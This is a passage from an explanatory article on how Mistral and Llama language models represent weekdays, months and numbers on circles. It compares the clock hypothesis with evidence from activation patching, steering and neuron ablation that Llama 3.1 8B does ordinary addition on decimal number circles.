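Here m is the average state, a(α) is a fixed list of numbers for each starting day, and b(β) is a fixed list for each interval. A regression finds the values of a and b that explain as much of the state as possible. The remainder, r, depends on the combination of starting day and interval.

This subtraction leaves the answer intact, because every row and column of the grid contains each answer exactly once. Any part of the state that depends only on the answer has the same average in every row and column, so a and b can't absorb it.

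At layer 25 of Mistral, the answers formed a very clear circle in the top two principal components of the remainder. The researchers also followed the last token from layer 17 to layer 29, adding one explanation at a time, and the answer circle accounted for more of the variation in later layers.

They then used the regression to check whether attention heads compute the answer. If a head did, adding the answer to the regression should explain much more of that head's output. For most of the influential heads before layer 25, this explained little more. In one layer 17 head, for example, the explained share rose only from 98% to 99%. Engels and colleagues concluded that the MLP blocks compute the answer, around layers 20 to 25. Their table contains exceptions, such as a layer 19 head whose explained share rose from 40% to 66% on the month questions, but that head had a small effect on the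 answer.

### The clock hypothesis

The separate circles for the starting day and the answer suggest that the model gets from one to the other by rotation. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this "clock" method in 2023 in small networks trained on modular addition. For example, the model would find the day five days after Friday by adding two angles. Counting Monday as day 0, Friday is day 4, so it lies four-sevenths of a turn round the circle, at 206°. Five days are five-sevenths of a turn, or 257°. The sum is 463°, which is one full turn plus 103°, Wednesday's position.

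A network stores coordinates rather than angles, but it can add angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(φ + ψ) = cos φ cos ψ − sin φ sin ψ

A similar formula gives the sine. Other small networks use a variant called the "pizza" method, which averages the two points and computes the answer from the midpoint's position.

Engels and colleagues only suggested that Mistral and Llama might use one of these methods in their later MLP blocks. In the first version of the paper, they acknowledged that they had not found a small set of neurons implementing the clock. The answer circle doesn't prove that the models use one of these methods either, because a model that reached Wednesday some other way could still store the result at Wednesday's place on a circle, if that is how it normally represents days.

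### Numbers on several circles

Two years later, Feucht and colleagues tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B and found a different method. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does use circles for the addition, but they represent numbers, and their periods suit the decimal system rather than the calendar.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had described such circles in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Each number has a position on a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Its position on the period-10 circle depends on its last digit, so 4, 14 and 24 share one point, and its position on the period-2 circle depends on whether it is odd or even.

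These circles have good causal support. In GPT-J, an older open model, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the hidden state on a number's token with one calculated from a fitted formula, much as Engels and his co-authors had done with days. At the best layer, the replacement had 86% of the effect of copying the whole state from another run. They also fitted the formula to numbers in a random order, and this version had no causal effect. The calendar experiments had no such control.

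To add two numbers, the model can solve a small problem on each circle separately. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the Feucht study, gives the sum 6 + 8 as an example:

| Circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 (14 wraps round) |

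These three results fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24. Circles with longer periods separate 14 from the other two. For example, on a circle of period 20, 14 lies opposite both 4 and 24.

The short periods help distinguish neighbouring numbers. A circle of period 100 could distinguish every number up to 100 by itself, but 14 and 15 are less than 4° apart on it, while on the circle of period 2 they are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons for odd and even numbers, probability shifted from the correct month to its neighbours.

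### Moving sums into calendar questions

Feucht and colleagues first found where the calculation happens. When they replaced the last token's whole state at layer 15, the interval changed but the starting day did not. For example, a patch from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" should give Saturday, two days after Thursday, and patches like this worked 81% of the time. The interval therefore reaches the last token before the starting day, which arrives by layer 18.

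The MLP block of layer 18 then combines them. Swapping the starting month within a small subspace worked reliably just before this block but succeeded about 80 percentage points less often just after it, where the answer became easy to swap instead. On pairs of questions not used in training, swapping the answer worked 98% of the time for weekdays and 85% for months. For plain sums such as "6+8=", the change came at the same block.

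If the model uses the same mechanism for calendar questions and plain sums, an intermediate result from one should work in the other. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the relevant subspace from a plain sum into a month question. Copying from "6+8=", for example, should make the model answer February regardless of the question. The altered model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for days, months and hours, and for months it was about as accurate as the unaltered model.

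The reverse patch, from a month question into an unrelated sum, is more informative. Patching from "six months after August" should make the model output 14. Such patches produced the predicted number more than 60% of the time and never produced a month. The 60% figure includes answers that were too high by 100, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that calendar questions leave the hundreds digit unset because their sums are always small.

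These patches also distinguished between sums that lead to the same month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March and would share a point on a twelve-month circle, but their patches produced different numbers when copied into plain addition. So at layer 18, the model still has the ordinary sum and has not yet reduced it modulo 12.

For weekdays, the patches fit only if Monday counts as 5 rather than 1, a shift the researchers identified from the results themselves. In a separate steering experiment, the best fit came from counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers admit they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. The evidence for ordinary addition is therefore clearer for months than for weekdays, even though Engels and his co-authors had their strongest results on weekdays.

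### Steering and removing neurons

For the steering experiment, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read the number circles using only plain sums, so the probes could not have learned a pattern peculiar to months. They then used the probes' directions to rewrite the sum during calendar questions. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, so changing it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, probability moved to the intended day, month or hour.

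However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius to produce the effect, and even then the answers to some questions, such as "three months after January", barely changed. At its natural strength, the signal might not control the answer by itself. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

The neuron experiments don't depend on an enlarged signal. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18's MLP block whose output fell largely within the subspace that carries the answer to plain sums. They found 28, or about 0.2% of the block. They then set either these neurons or all the others in the block to zero:

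| Task | Unaltered | 28 neurons removed | All others in the block removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays (intervals of 1–7) | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months (intervals of 1–12) | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |

The fourth column shows that the model hardly needs the 99.8% of the block outside the 28 neurons for these questions. But without those 28, the model still answers weekday and month questions well above chance, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

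As expected from the number circles, the neurons also fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. One neuron of period 10 responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. So a related Llama model has a small set of neurons of the kind that Engels and his co-authors had looked for, but these neurons add ordinary numbers.

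### The missing circle at layer 18

If Llama added by rotating the weekday or month circle, that circle should be present where the addition happens. Feucht and colleagues fitted circular probes to the last token and could not reliably find an answer circle until layers 22 to 25, although the answer could already be swapped after layer 18.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the probes used only the top five principal components, and Engels and colleagues had found that the starting day and interval can keep PCA from finding the answer circle. The probes might have missed a circle at layer 18 for the same reason. The patches that distinguished 3 from 15 are better evidence, because they don't depend on whether a probe finds a shape.

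Feucht and colleagues also point out that Llama 3.1 8B made more mistakes when the answer passed the end of the year, whereas a rotation should be equally easy anywhere on the circle. With intervals of up to 24 months, the model answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was larger. Longer intervals may explain part of that gap, since they make a larger sum more likely.

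The original experiments do not show the same weakness. Of the 144 month questions, 78 run past the end of the year, and Llama 3 8B answered 77 of those correctly. Mistral missed 13 of the 78 and six of the other 66, a much smaller gap. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* used a prompt almost identical to the original and reports 95% accuracy on months for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored about 82% with the newer wording.

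### Why the swaps still work

The successful swaps are consistent with this because they act before the model forms the sum. The circle patch changes the starting day's token in the early layers, where the circle indicates which day the question named. The model forms the sum later, on the last token. If a patch changes August to September on the month circle, the model can copy September forward, treat it as 9 instead of 8, and add six as usual. The answer then changes correctly without any rotation of the month circle by six months.

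The 2026 results are therefore evidence against a stronger reading of the original experiments, that the model adds by rotating the weekday or month circle. Llama may still use a clock-like method on its number circles, which is how Kantamneni and Tegmark explain plain addition.

The two sets of timings are also consistent. Engels and colleagues found the answer around layers 20 to 25, somewhat later than the sum that Feucht and colleagues found at layer 18. Engels and colleagues were looking for the finished day or month, so they probably detected the result after the model had converted it from a number.

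*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics* also tested changing the direction of the starting month's hidden state while keeping its length the same. This had little effect at any depth, which is harder to reconcile with the swaps. Patching the whole layer in the original experiments also replaced the state with a typical one for another month, and that worked well in the early layers. The study does not compare the two results.

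### Mistral and the final conversion

Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 8B and caution that the mechanism may not generalise to other models. Removing the 28 neurons still reduced accuracy when they reworded their questions, but they did not test the wording that Engels and his co-authors used.

For Mistral, the evidence is indirect. Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a circle for each decimal digit in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Moving a number around one of these circles often changed its value as expected, so Mistral has at least some of the parts that ordinary addition would need. But the two models split numbers into tokens differently, which could affect how they add. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that in models trained from scratch on addition, how numbers are split into tokens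 determines whether circles emerge at all.

*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics* included a later version of Mistral 7B. As in the Llama and Qwen models it tested, changes to the starting month or the interval lost most of their effect about two-thirds of the way through the layers, after which changes to the last token had the larger effect. This happened at nearly the same depth for months, days and clock hours. The result suggests that Mistral follows a similar route, but either a clock method or ordinary addition could produce that timing.

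Explanation via regression could help show whether Mistral adds ordinary numbers or rotates a circle. If it adds numbers, the unwrapped sum should explain its hidden states better than the answer does in the layers just before the answer circle appears. If it rotates a circle, month questions with sums of 3 and 15 should produce similar hidden states from the start.

The last step is also unexplained in Llama. Feucht and colleagues show that the model converts 14 to February, but leave how it does so for future work. The conversion is evidently a weak point, because when the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, patches into plain addition still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. The answer circle appears in the layers after the sum, so it could be part of the conversion or just the form in which the model stores the result.
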